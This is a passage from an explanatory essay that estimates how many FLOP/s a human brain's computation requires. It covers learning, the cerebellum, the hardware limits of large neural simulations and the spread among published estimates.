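Energy use also suggests a limit on how much computation learning adds. By Lennie's estimates, 54% of the neocortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling by neurons: 28% to maintaining their resting voltage, 13% to reversing the ion flows from spikes and 13% to the spikes themselves. Another 10% maintains the resting voltage of glia. The remaining 36% covers everything else, including learning and the cells' basic upkeep. If computation were proportional to energy, learning would add at most two-thirds to the computation done by signalling.

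Carlsmith finds this suggestive, since it would be odd for the part of a computer that does 99% of the processing to use less than half the energy. But the ratio of energy to processing may be very different in a cell. One spike uses more than two billion molecules of ATP, most of it to move ions across long stretches of membrane, while a chemical reaction inside a synapse can use just a few. If learning used 36% of the brain's 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, and the equivalent of one FLOP took ten molecules, that would be enough for 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The energy supply therefore doesn't rule out learning that needs far more computation than signalling.

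### One FLOP or a thousand?

Estimates for a whole synapse, including learning, differ by a factor of about 1,000. Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) estimates that the brain has about 10^14 synapses, each receiving about 0.1 spikes per second and needing about 1 FLOP per spike, for a total of 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes treats 10^14 FLOP/s, or 1 FLOP per synapse per second, as a very conservative upper limit. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, estimates about 1,000 FLOPs per synapse per second, or 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

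Dalrymple says his figure would be much lower without learning and memory. He imagines about ten interacting chemical variables in each compartment, each changing about 100 times per second in ways that no simple linear rule captures. That makes about 1,000 updates per second per compartment. He accepts that many of these processes are too slow to affect what a neuron does at the moment, but argues that this is no reason to leave them out of learning. Carlsmith cites a similar figure from the neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla, who suggested that a neuron's chemistry performs about a million computations per second. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to 8.6 × 10^16 per second, though a chemical computation isn't the same as a FLOP.

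Byrnes objects to simulating the chemistry at all, much as he did in his reply to Dettmers. He thinks programmers who understood the brain's learning method could implement it directly, and that this might take 100 times less computation, though he says he is not justifying that number. He gives the example of a programmer who needed a 3-gigahertz PC to reproduce a Super Nintendo perfectly in software. The console ran at about 3 megahertz, and less faithful programs had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

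But the people who wrote the faster programs knew what the console was supposed to do, while nobody knows the brain's learning rule. Synapses certainly contain many interacting chemicals, but Dalrymple offers no evidence that learning needs ten of them updated 100 times per second. If it did, 1,000 FLOPs might be too few, since each update of a non-linear system takes several operations. Benna and Fusi's chain shows that a synapse can have many useful variables but need few FLOPs, because most of them change slowly. The evidence therefore supports a figure closer to Byrnes's, plus a few FLOPs per event for learning, but it can't exclude Dalrymple's.

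Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which greatly outnumber its synapses. An estimate that doubles the computation to account for learning would then have to double a larger number. If the brain adjusted 100 channels for every synapse, at 1 FLOP each per synaptic event, learning would take 10^16 FLOP/s. The total would be much smaller if a neuron could set only how many channels of each type are in a stretch of membrane, and not how each channel behaves.

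### Other chemicals, glia and electrical synapses

Most estimates add nothing for signals other than spikes, and Carlsmith's best guess is that including them wouldn't raise the total much. Neuropeptides, larger molecules than ordinary neurotransmitters, illustrate why. In one part of the brain, an axon ending may receive about 400 spikes for every packet of neuropeptide it releases. The molecules can last for minutes and drift hundreds of micrometres, so they affect groups of cells, and a model might need only one concentration for a whole patch of tissue. These signals matter to behaviour, and gene activity suggests that dozens of distinct neuropeptide networks link cortical neurons. But even if a model tracked 100 chemicals separately for every neuron, updating each concentration ten times per second at 10 FLOPs per update would take only 8.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Justifying a much higher figure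 would require evidence that these chemicals act separately and quickly at individual synapses.

Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so if each needed as much computation as a neuron, they would roughly double the computation attributed to neurons. They probably need less, because the average non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. The best candidates for processing information are astrocytes, star-shaped cells that make up perhaps 20 to 40% of glia. In zebrafish, they accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions aren't working and then trigger a change in behaviour. One human astrocyte may influence about two million synapses, and astrocytes can detect activity at a single synapse and respond within about a tenth of a second. If the brain's performance depended on a separate astrocyte response at every synapse, the computation needed would grow with the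 number of synapses instead of the number of cells. At ten updates per second and 10 FLOPs per update, that would take 10^16 FLOP/s.

Electrical synapses are fast and precise but much rarer than chemical ones. Pearlmutter expected them to be easy to model because the current is roughly proportional to the voltage difference between the two cells. But a program may have to update them every millisecond instead of waiting for spikes. One electrical synapse per neuron, at 4 FLOPs per update, would take 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and 100 per neuron would take 3.4 × 10^16. Leaving them out is safe only if they are rare, or if a model can treat tightly connected neurons as a single unit, as some models already do.

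## Which parts of the brain have to be counted?

The estimates so far cover the whole brain. About 80% of its neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that helps to coordinate movement. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and some of them hold ordinary jobs. Leaving it out lowers an estimate about fivefold if most of the arithmetic is used to update neurons, but only by a few per cent if most of it is used for synapses.

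### Neurons and synapses in each region

The 2009 study behind the figure of 86 billion neurons counted the neurons in three parts of the brain separately. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports the results, and the table combines them with a rough number of synapses for each part. The last row covers structures such as the brainstem, the thalamus and the basal ganglia. Its share of the neurons comes from BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements.

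| Region | Neurons | Share of neurons | Share of mass | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 19% | 82% | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 80% | 10% | about 3 × 10^12 |
| Everything else | 0.7 billion | 0.8% | 8% | up to 7 × 10^12 |

Other studies give different totals. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies whose average counts for the cortex range from 10.2 to 21 billion neurons. In each study, the counts differed at least twofold between individuals. Herculano-Houzel cites older work that found 101 billion neurons in the cerebellum and 21 to 26 billion in the cortex. Even by those counts, the cerebellum has about four-fifths of the neurons.

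The synapse figure for the cortex is from AI Impacts. For the cerebellum, a rough figure follows from its two best-known types of cell. Most of its neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and have only a handful of inputs each. The cerebellum also has about 15 million Purkinje cells, which have enormous, flat dendritic trees and may receive as many as 200,000 inputs each. Treating all 69 billion neurons as granule cells with five inputs gives:

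- 69 billion granule cells × 5 inputs = 3.5 × 10^11 synapses
- 15 million Purkinje cells × 200,000 inputs = 3 × 10^12 synapses

The cerebellum's total is 3.3 × 10^12 synapses, or 2.4% of the number in the cortex. Most of them are on Purkinje cells, although only about one in 4,600 of the cerebellum's neurons is a Purkinje cell. The calculation leaves out inputs to the cerebellum's interneurons, but even doubling the total would give the cerebellum less than 5% as many synapses as the cortex. The last row of the table assumes 10,000 synapses per neuron, which is probably an overestimate.

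AI Impacts estimates that the whole brain has 1.3 to 2.3 times as many synapses as the cortex, because the neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume and uses about 44% of its energy. This leaves 4 × 10^13 to 1.8 × 10^14 synapses outside the cortex, at least four times the total in the table. Volume and energy are indirect guides to the number of synapses, though. Carlsmith puts the cerebellum at about 10% of the brain's volume and less than 10% of its energy use, so even if synapses were spread in proportion to energy, it would have less than a tenth of them.

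### When does the cerebellum dominate?

The next table includes computation for both neurons and synapses. Each neuron needs 13,000 FLOP/s, enough to run the Izhikevich model in 1-millisecond steps, and each synapse receives one spike per second. The last column gives the factor by which the total falls when the cerebellum is left out.

| FLOPs per synaptic event | Cortex (FLOP/s) | Cerebellum (FLOP/s) | Whole brain (FLOP/s) | Reduction |
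|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neurons only) | 2.1 × 10^14 | 9.0 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^14 | 9.0 × 10^14 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^15 | 9.3 × 10^14 | 2.6 × 10^15 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 1.1 |

The cerebellum accounts for more of the total at lower firing rates, because they reduce the computation for synapses but not for neurons. In the row for 10 FLOPs per event, leaving out the cerebellum lowers the total threefold at Lennie's 0.16 spikes per second, instead of 1.6-fold. Cerebellar synapses may also receive spikes more often than cortical ones. If they received them ten times as often, the cerebellum would account for about 18% of the brain's synaptic events instead of 2%.

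The first two rows probably overstate the computation that granule cells need. A granule cell has only five inputs, so the gaps between incoming spikes are long enough for a simulation to save computation by skipping them, unlike in a neuron with thousands of inputs. If each input carries ten spikes per second, the cell receives 50 spikes per second, and an event-driven leaky integrate-and-fire model needs about 14 FLOPs for each spike. All 69 billion granule cells would then need 4.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 700 FLOP/s per cell, which is about a nineteenth of the figure in the table. With this lower figure and one FLOP per synaptic event, leaving out the cerebellum would reduce the whole-brain total by only about 12%. This assumes that such a simple model is good enough for granule cells, which seems more likely than for cells with thousands of inputs.

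The same reasoning lowers the estimates for detailed dendrites. The smallest network that imitated a cortical pyramidal cell needed 1.1 × 10^7 FLOP/s, or about 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons. But granule cells have only a few short dendrites, so there is little need to use such a network for them. Using it only for the 16.7 billion neurons outside the cerebellum takes 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Purkinje cells have about 156 times as many inputs as the simulated pyramidal cell, and using a network 156 times as large for each of them would add 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The total is about 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is four or five times lower than the first figure and still includes every region.

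Elephants show the problem with assigning every neuron the same amount of computation. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. At 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, the elephant's brain would need 3.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s and a person's 1.1 × 10^15. But 251 billion of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, which leaves about 6 billion elsewhere, compared with 17 billion in a person. The team suggests the extra cerebellar neurons may be related to specialised senses and movement.

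### People born without a cerebellum

Anatomists used to tell students that a person could be born without a cerebellum and have no symptoms. *Life without a cerebellum* (Lemon and Edgley, 2010) discusses the main source of this story, H.C., a manual labourer who died at 76. Only a dissection after his death revealed that his cerebellum was almost entirely missing. Medical notes found decades later record slurred speech, a squint and trouble walking, although a neurological decline in his last nine years may have caused some of this.

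Doctors studied a second patient, H.K., during her lifetime. She was 59 and had only small remnants of a cerebellum. She had learned to speak late and never learned to read or write, but she worked in an electronics workshop. On tests, she showed mild to moderate impairments in IQ, planning, memory and attention. She also did not acquire a conditioned eye blink, a form of learning that depends on the cerebellum in animals.

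*Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes a 55-year-old accountant and a 70-year-old retired mechanic whose scans showed no cerebellar tissue. Both had had poor balance since childhood and had trouble speaking clearly, and the mechanic had left school after the fifth grade. The accountant was diagnosed with cerebral palsy at age two, and nobody scanned her brain until she sought help for back pain.

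Other patients are much more impaired. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) reports severe cognitive impairment in a 61-year-old man and mild impairment in a 26-year-old woman, although the upper part of the brain looked normal in both. In *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues (2022) review cases that range from normal intelligence to serious problems with language, reasoning and social behaviour. They followed one girl from age 5 to 15, and her thinking and behaviour got worse in adolescence. But she also had a malformed cortex and rare genetic variants, so her decline can't be attributed to the cerebellum alone.

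The published cases can't establish how well a typical person would do without a cerebellum, because they are a poor sample. Many people with the condition die young, which removes some of the worst affected, while people with mild symptoms may never have a scan.

### Does the cerebellum help with thinking?

Adults with damage to the cerebellum can develop cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome. Leck and Pickett list its symptoms as blunted emotions and problems with executive functions such as planning, spatial tasks, and producing language. Lemon and Edgley caution that these deficits tend to be mild, and that poor motor control can itself lower test scores. A patient who has to concentrate on posture and hand movements has less attention left for the test.

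Imaging gives some evidence that the cerebellum has a role in planning. *Learning to live without the cerebellum* describes a man who had no cerebellum. His scans showed impaired activity in the network for executive control, which includes areas of cortex that are strongly connected to the cerebellum in other people. Herculano-Houzel found that, across the mammals she compared, species with more neurons in the cortex also have more in the cerebellum. This would be surprising if the cerebellum contributed nothing to what a larger cortex does, though it may only mean that more capable animals also need better control of movement.

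A person who does accounts without a cerebellum is good evidence that the rest of a human brain can be enough for accounting. Other regions may have taken over some of the cerebellum's work, but an estimate for those regions already includes that work. However, those regions had a lifetime to adapt. Lemon and Edgley note that people who lose their cerebellum as adults are much worse off than people who never had one, so deleting the cerebellum from a finished simulation of an ordinary brain would probably damage the simulation. The cases also don't show how much of the brain is needed for tasks that the patients can't do.

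### People with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of the cerebrum to stop severe seizures. Carlsmith cites a 2004 study by Pulsifer and colleagues of 71 patients who had this operation. The study compared IQ before and after surgery for 53 of them, and 34 of those had IQ changes of less than 15 points, which is one standard deviation in the general population.

A stable IQ score after the operation is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the hemisphere was already diseased. The score shows that the patient lost little by losing tissue that was working badly, but it could still be well below average, and a healthy hemisphere may contribute more. The possible reduction in computation is also small, since half the cortex still needs about half the computation.

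### What should an estimate include?

Carlsmith counts the whole brain because he wants a figure that covers everything people can do, including tasks such as neurosurgery and calligraphy that may depend on the cerebellum. He also thinks it would be surprising for evolution to maintain large regions that use a lot of energy but serve no purpose. But he accepts that many tasks don't need the whole brain, possibly including some that matter most to AI developers, such as language processing and scientific reasoning.

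Someone interested only in those tasks could count just the cortex and the structures that work most closely with it, such as the thalamus and basal ganglia. Anthony Zador's estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s covers the cortex alone. Adding the other structures makes little difference, because all the regions outside the cortex and cerebellum together have only 0.7 billion neurons. The missing-cerebellum cases give some support for leaving out the cerebellum, but H.K.'s difficulties with planning and memory are a reason to doubt that a computer sized this way would match normal human performance, even on purely intellectual tasks.

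Steven Byrnes instead separates the regions that learn during a person's life, including the cortex and cerebellum, from mostly innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that steer the learning through drives such as hunger and curiosity. The steering circuits have less than 1% of the brain's neurons, so they don't affect an estimate of computing power much. They may still be difficult to reproduce, because a programmer would have to work out what they do instead of letting them learn it.

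Excluding the cerebellum therefore lowers an estimate by at most 0.7 orders of magnitude, and by less than 0.1 if synapses need most of the computation. Excluding one cerebral hemisphere as well would bring the total reduction to one order of magnitude if every neuron needs the same computation, and to 0.3 if synapses need most of it. But none of these patients lacked both a cerebellum and a hemisphere, and the people who manage without a cerebellum may need both hemispheres to compensate.

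## What have large brain simulations needed in practice?

Several teams have simulated networks with about as many neurons as the human brain. They used supercomputers with far more FLOP/s than the formula calls for, yet the runs whose speed is known were tens or hundreds of times slower than real time. Much of the gap arises because processors spend most of their time waiting for data from memory and for spikes from other processors.

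### The largest runs

One of the first human-scale simulations covered only the cerebellum. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues simulated 68 billion neurons on Japan's K computer in work published in 2021, and each second of activity took 578 seconds to compute. A team at Fudan University then simulated a whole brain on 14,012 GPUs. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that this network of 86 billion neurons ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Both teams used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with four types of receptor.

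In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) doubled the number of synapses to 100 trillion, using LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their model also uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, but with simpler synapses. In 2025, Kuriyama and colleagues simulated a smaller network in more biophysical detail. Their model of the mouse cortex has 9 million neurons and ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer.

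Another often-cited figure, 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses on the supercomputer JUPITER, is a projection. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran networks of up to about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on up to 1,024 GPUs of a different machine. To estimate the needs of larger networks, they had each of four GPUs build only its own share of a network. They measured memory use and construction time but did not simulate activity in these tests. Futurism's *Computer Brain* described the result as a demonstration on JUPITER, which the team does not claim. For comparison, Golosio and colleagues put the largest benchmarks of NEST, a widely used simulator, at about 10^9 neurons and 10^13 synapses.

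The table includes a smaller run by the same team, which modeled 32 vision-related areas of macaque cortex. A node is one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer. A dash marks a missing value.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | FLOP/s | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 82,944 nodes | 1.1 × 10^16 (peak) | 578 |
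| Human brain, Fudan | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 14,012 GPUs | – | 65 to 119 |
| Macaque visual areas | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point neurons | 32 GPUs | – | about 15 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Biophysically detailed | 145,728 nodes | 7.3 × 10^15 (used) | – |
| Human brain, LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 18,432 nodes | 2.2 × 10^18 (peak), 2.4 × 10^16 (used) | – |

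### FLOP/s per neuron and per synapse

The cerebellum run allows the most complete comparison with the formula, because its size, its slowdown and the machine's peak speed are all known. At 1.13 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the K computer could have done 6.5 × 10^18 FLOPs in 578 seconds. For one second of activity, this comes to:

- 9.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s for each neuron
- 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s for each synapse

The formula gives a much lower figure. The average neuron in this network has only 79 synapses, so nearly all the arithmetic goes into updating neurons. Each update takes roughly 50 FLOPs: 5 for the leaking voltage and the threshold, 16 for the shared filters of the four receptor types, 12 to turn their conductances into currents, and about 15 for the NMDA receptors' dependence on voltage. Simulations like this typically use steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so each neuron needs 5 × 10^5 FLOP/s, or about 6,300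 per synapse. The machine's peak speed was therefore about 190 times the formula's figure. With 1-millisecond steps, it would be about 1,900 times.

A computer's peak speed is how fast its processors could do arithmetic if they never had to wait. Feng and colleagues measured their program's speed at 2.44 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which was 1.1% of the peak speed of the nodes they used. If the K computer also reached about 1% of its peak, that would by itself explain a hundredfold gap.

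The team also reports a "strong-scaling efficiency" of 94%, meaning that the simulation ran about 3.8 times as fast on four times as many nodes. A program can have a high strong-scaling efficiency even if its processors are idle most of the time, as long as they are equally idle on the smaller machine.

While it ran, the LineShine simulation did 2.8 × 10^5 FLOP/s per neuron and 244 FLOP/s per synapse. At 10 FLOPs per update and 0.1-millisecond steps, the formula predicts 10^5 per neuron and 86 per synapse for a real-time simulation, so at that speed the model should have run almost three times faster than real time. It is unclear whether it ran anywhere near that fast, because Feng and colleagues report about 2,900 seconds of computation but not how much brain activity this covered. In that time the machine would have done 7 × 10^19 FLOPs, enough by the formula for more than two hours of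 activity. If the run covered only ten seconds of activity, the program did about 800 times as much arithmetic as the formula predicts, and waiting would explain only part of the gap.

Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the mouse cortex run, which simulated detailed neurons directly. That is 2.8 × 10^5 FLOP/s per synapse and 8.1 × 10^8 per neuron, almost 700 times what a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neuron needs. Unless the run was faster than real time, simulating 86 billion neurons the same way in real time would take at least 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Networks trained to imitate a detailed neuron need far less, about 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

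### Waiting for memory

Simulating a synapse moves a lot of data for very little arithmetic. When a spike arrives, the program fetches the synapse's weight and the address of its target neuron, reads that neuron's running total, adds the weight and writes the new total back. If each of these synaptic events moves 16 bytes, a LineShine node, whose fast memory delivers about 8 × 10^12 bytes per second, can process at most 5 × 10^11 events per second. At one FLOP per event, that is 0.4% of the node's peak speed.

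In practice the limit is lower, because a neuron's targets are scattered across memory. Feng and colleagues therefore keep the synapses in the fastest memory and have the processor fetch the next synapse while it works on the current one. Fetching several synapses ahead made the program slower, because few synapses are active in any one step, so most of the extra data went unused.

Memory also limits how large a network can be. The macaque model fits on eight GPUs with 64 gigabytes of memory each, or about 21 bytes per synapse. The LineShine simulation needs at least 4,608 nodes, which together have 2.7 petabytes of memory, or 27 bytes per synapse. At those rates, 10^15 synapses would need 21 to 27 petabytes, while El Capitan, one of the largest supercomputers, has 5.4 petabytes.

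The Fudan team had only about 4.7 bytes of GPU memory per synapse, and memory largely determined how many neurons it could put on each GPU. Golosio and colleagues note that the Fudan program doesn't store information about individual synapses.

A simulation can save memory by regenerating synapses when they are needed. If a random number generator chose the connections, a program can store the generator's starting value and reproduce the same connections each time a neuron fires. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, this method and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of its original level. A University of Sussex team used the same idea to run the macaque model on a single desktop GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo ‘Almost-Unlimited Size’ Brain Simulations Using GPUs*, the run took 35% less time than an earlier one on a supercomputer.

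But this works only if the synapses are random and never change. A person's synapses hold what that person has learned, and no short starting value could reproduce them. A simulation that learned would have to store its weights, so it couldn't save memory this way.

### Waiting for spikes

A neuron's targets may be on thousands of different processors, and the simulation must send each spike to all of them. Golosio and colleagues describe this communication between nodes as the main bottleneck in simulations of point neurons. In models with many compartments, arithmetic takes a larger share of the run time.

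The messages are too small for the network to carry efficiently. In the LineShine simulation, each process sends its spikes to about 19,000 others, in messages that average 357 bytes. Network links approach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes, so sending each message separately would use about 4% of a link's capacity.

Feng and colleagues combine messages going in the same direction. They also use the time that spikes take to travel along axons. This delay averages 76 time steps in their model, so a spike can cross the machine's network while the processors work on other steps. With these changes, the whole program ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it did with standard communication software.

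Adding processors eventually stops helping, because each has less arithmetic to do while messages travel between them. When the team simulated half a brain, efficiency was 93% on 9,216 nodes but fell to 71% on 18,432. Real-time simulation makes this harder, because the machine must finish each 0.1-millisecond step within 0.1 milliseconds.

The Fudan results suggest that much of the running time depends little on the number of spikes. Raising the average firing rate from 7 to 30 spikes per second produced 4.3 times as many spikes, but the simulation took only 1.8 times as long. If this trend is linear, a silent network would still have run about 49 times slower than real time, because updating every neuron and synchronizing thousands of GPUs take time whether or not neurons fire. Lower firing rates would therefore not have sped up the simulation much, even though the lowest rate tested was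 more than 40 times Lennie's estimate.

### What would a human brain need on current hardware?

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates requirements for two kinds of model, a simpler one with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and another with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons of five compartments each and synapses with short-term plasticity. For a mouse brain, each neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, for a total of about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPU is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take four to seven of them.

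The website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the same memory for a mouse brain but 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 50 to 100 times as much computing power. The two computing figures may reflect different ways of counting, since the full report estimates time-stepped and event-driven simulation separately. For a human brain, the website gives about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes.

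The human figure corresponds to 10^14 synapses each using 10 FLOPs every 0.1 milliseconds. It is far above most of the formula's estimates because it appears to include arithmetic for silent synapses. The full report estimates that updating synapses only when spikes arrive would lower the requirement by several orders of magnitude, even if the program still updated detailed neurons at every step. But according to the report, tracking so many separate events could cancel some of the saving in a large network that fires often.

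Faster processors alone won't remove the limits on memory and communication. Over the past two decades, peak FLOP/s have grown 3-fold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the speed of connections between chips over the same interval. El Capitan has about 42,000 times the computing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

All these estimates depend on the level of detail, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider the necessary level unknown. They repeat the range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s from Sandberg and Bostrom's table without narrowing it. Neither of their two models includes long-term plasticity, so a brain simulated with either one couldn't form new memories. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out the computation needed to fit a model to experimental data, which they consider too variable to estimate.

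### Human-sized networks with invented wiring

Computers can now simulate brain-sized networks, but these networks don't do what a brain does. Nobody has mapped all the connections in a human brain, so the teams had to invent most of them. The Fudan team divided brain scans into 3-millimetre cubes and used the scans to set the probability of a connection between any two cubes. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes the platform, puts the real brain at about a thousand trillion synapses, roughly 20 times as many as the simulation had. The model gave neurons in the cortex an average of 1,000 inputs and neurons in the cerebellum and brainstem only 100.

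The Fudan team then tuned its model to match functional MRI scans, which detect changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The tuned model's signals had a correlation of 0.75 with the real ones across the cortex. The model also predicted how people rated emotional images, with a correlation of 0.66. These results are weak evidence that the individual neurons behave correctly, because a cube 3 millimetres across contains about two million neurons on average, and many wiring patterns could produce the same combined signal.

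Feng and colleagues drew their synaptic weights and delays from normal distributions and kept the weights fixed. They show the activity of 5,638 neurons in a normal and an epileptic version of the network, but they didn't give the network a task. The cerebellum simulation did perform a task, reproducing a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. During the reflex, its Purkinje cells fired 50 to 80 times per second, which is within the range seen in animals. This tested the simulation's function, though one reflex is a very small part of what the cerebellum does.

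Such simulations can still be useful for research. Dueweke, writing for the Allen Institute, suggests using the mouse cortex model to study how seizures spread. Markus Diesmann, one of the researchers behind the JUPITER projection, argues that large networks can do qualitatively different things from small ones, which would be a reason to simulate at full scale even with approximate wiring. But a University of Sussex researcher warns in the same Futurism article that "we can't actually build brains."

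A human-scale simulation measures what a particular program needs to run a particular set of equations. Those equations may include more or less detail than the brain's performance requires, so the simulation doesn't test the formula for estimating the brain's computing power.

### A worm with about 300 neurons

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. A map of its wiring published in 1986 shows around 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 electrical ones. Even if each neuron had 100 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, simulating all 300 neurons would take about 3.6 × 10^10 FLOP/s. An ordinary laptop can supply that, but nobody has built a model that reproduces everything the worm does.

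OpenWorm began in 2011, and its simulated worm can crawl. But signals in the model travel only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't use its senses to adjust its movements. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm includes basic sensing and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement. A real worm also learns to approach smells it associates with food and avoid those it associates with harm, and it searches an area systematically when food disappears.

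The modellers lack data. Electrical recordings exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm borrows values from other species. One of the larger sets of recordings covers about 150 neurons in the head, measured less than twice per second for 16 minutes per animal. The wiring map also doesn't fully show how signals travel. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the map because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside synapses.

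*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report's findings, concludes that the main barrier to better models is experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. The worm strongly supports that view, since its modellers have had more than enough computing power for years. But the worm is little help in estimating how many FLOP/s a human brain needs. Most of its neurons are thought not to fire spikes, so the formula's count of synaptic events doesn't apply to them.

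Models of the fruit fly brain provide some evidence that accurate wiring helps. An adult fly has about 140,000 neurons, and models based on its complete wiring diagram have successfully predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. These models are hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the human-scale ones, but researchers can check their predictions against the animal.

Computing power and data both remain obstacles to simulating a human brain. The Allen Institute expects that emulating one would take something like an entire data centre and is probably a few decades away. Even with that much computing power, researchers might have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the chemicals they release.

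## Why do published estimates differ so much?

AI Impacts compiled a list of published estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain. They range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, though AI Impacts says some don't look credible even at first glance. Henry Markram's figure for a molecular simulation of the brain is higher still, at 4 × 10^29. Most of this spread reflects how much biology each author includes. Estimates that count only spikes at synapses range from about 10^12 to 10^17, and they differ mainly because their authors used different synapse counts, firing rates and units.

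### The same formula with different numbers

In an early example, *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989) multiplied 10^15 synapses by about 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. Carlsmith lists similar calculations by Carver Mead (1990), Robert Freitas (1996), Ray Kurzweil (1999 and 2005) and Max Tegmark (2017).

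Two papers also make their own estimates. *More than MACs* (2025), which compares the energy efficiency of brains and AI chips, counts each synaptic event as one operation. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) instead counts 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs each time a neuron fires.

| Source | Synapses | Spikes per second | Counted per synaptic event | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
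| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 1 synapse operation | 10^16 |
| Mead | 10^16 | 10 | 1 complex operation | 10^16 |
| Freitas | 10^13 | 10 | 1 bit, or 1/64 of a FLOP | about 10^12 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits | 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^14 | 200 | 1,000 calculations | 10^19 |
| Tegmark | 10^15 | 1 | 1 FLOP | 10^15 |
| Carlsmith | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 FLOPs | 10^13 to 10^17 |
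| *More than MACs* | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.7 | 1 operation | 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | – | 1,000 to 2,000 | – | 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 |

Some published totals don't equal the product of their inputs. Mead's inputs multiply to 10^17, which is not the total he gives, and Carlsmith notes that something in the estimate appears to be wrong. Bostrom's inputs multiply to 2.5 × 10^17, which he gives as 10^17.

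The estimates also use different units. Freitas got 10^14 bits per second and divided by 64, because supercomputers of the time worked with 64-bit numbers. The division is hard to justify if each spike requires an addition, since adding 64 synaptic weights to 64 different neurons takes 64 additions, no matter how few bits the spikes carry.

The highest firing rates in the table are closer to maximum rates or simulation step rates than to averages. Kurzweil's 200 comes from a "reset time" of 5 milliseconds, so it is closer to the maximum rate at which a connection could be used. Bostrom explains in a note that his 100 signals per second correspond to simulating the brain in steps of 10 milliseconds, and that steps of 1 millisecond would make the estimate ten times larger, so in effect he counts operations per time step. The neuromorphic paper uses the maximum rate set by the refractory period,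 the short interval after a spike in which a neuron can't fire again. At Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second, the paper's FLOPs per spike would give only 1.4 × 10^13 to 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Its second method, based on the brain's storage capacity, gives 6.24 × 10^18.

### Three estimates with the same inputs

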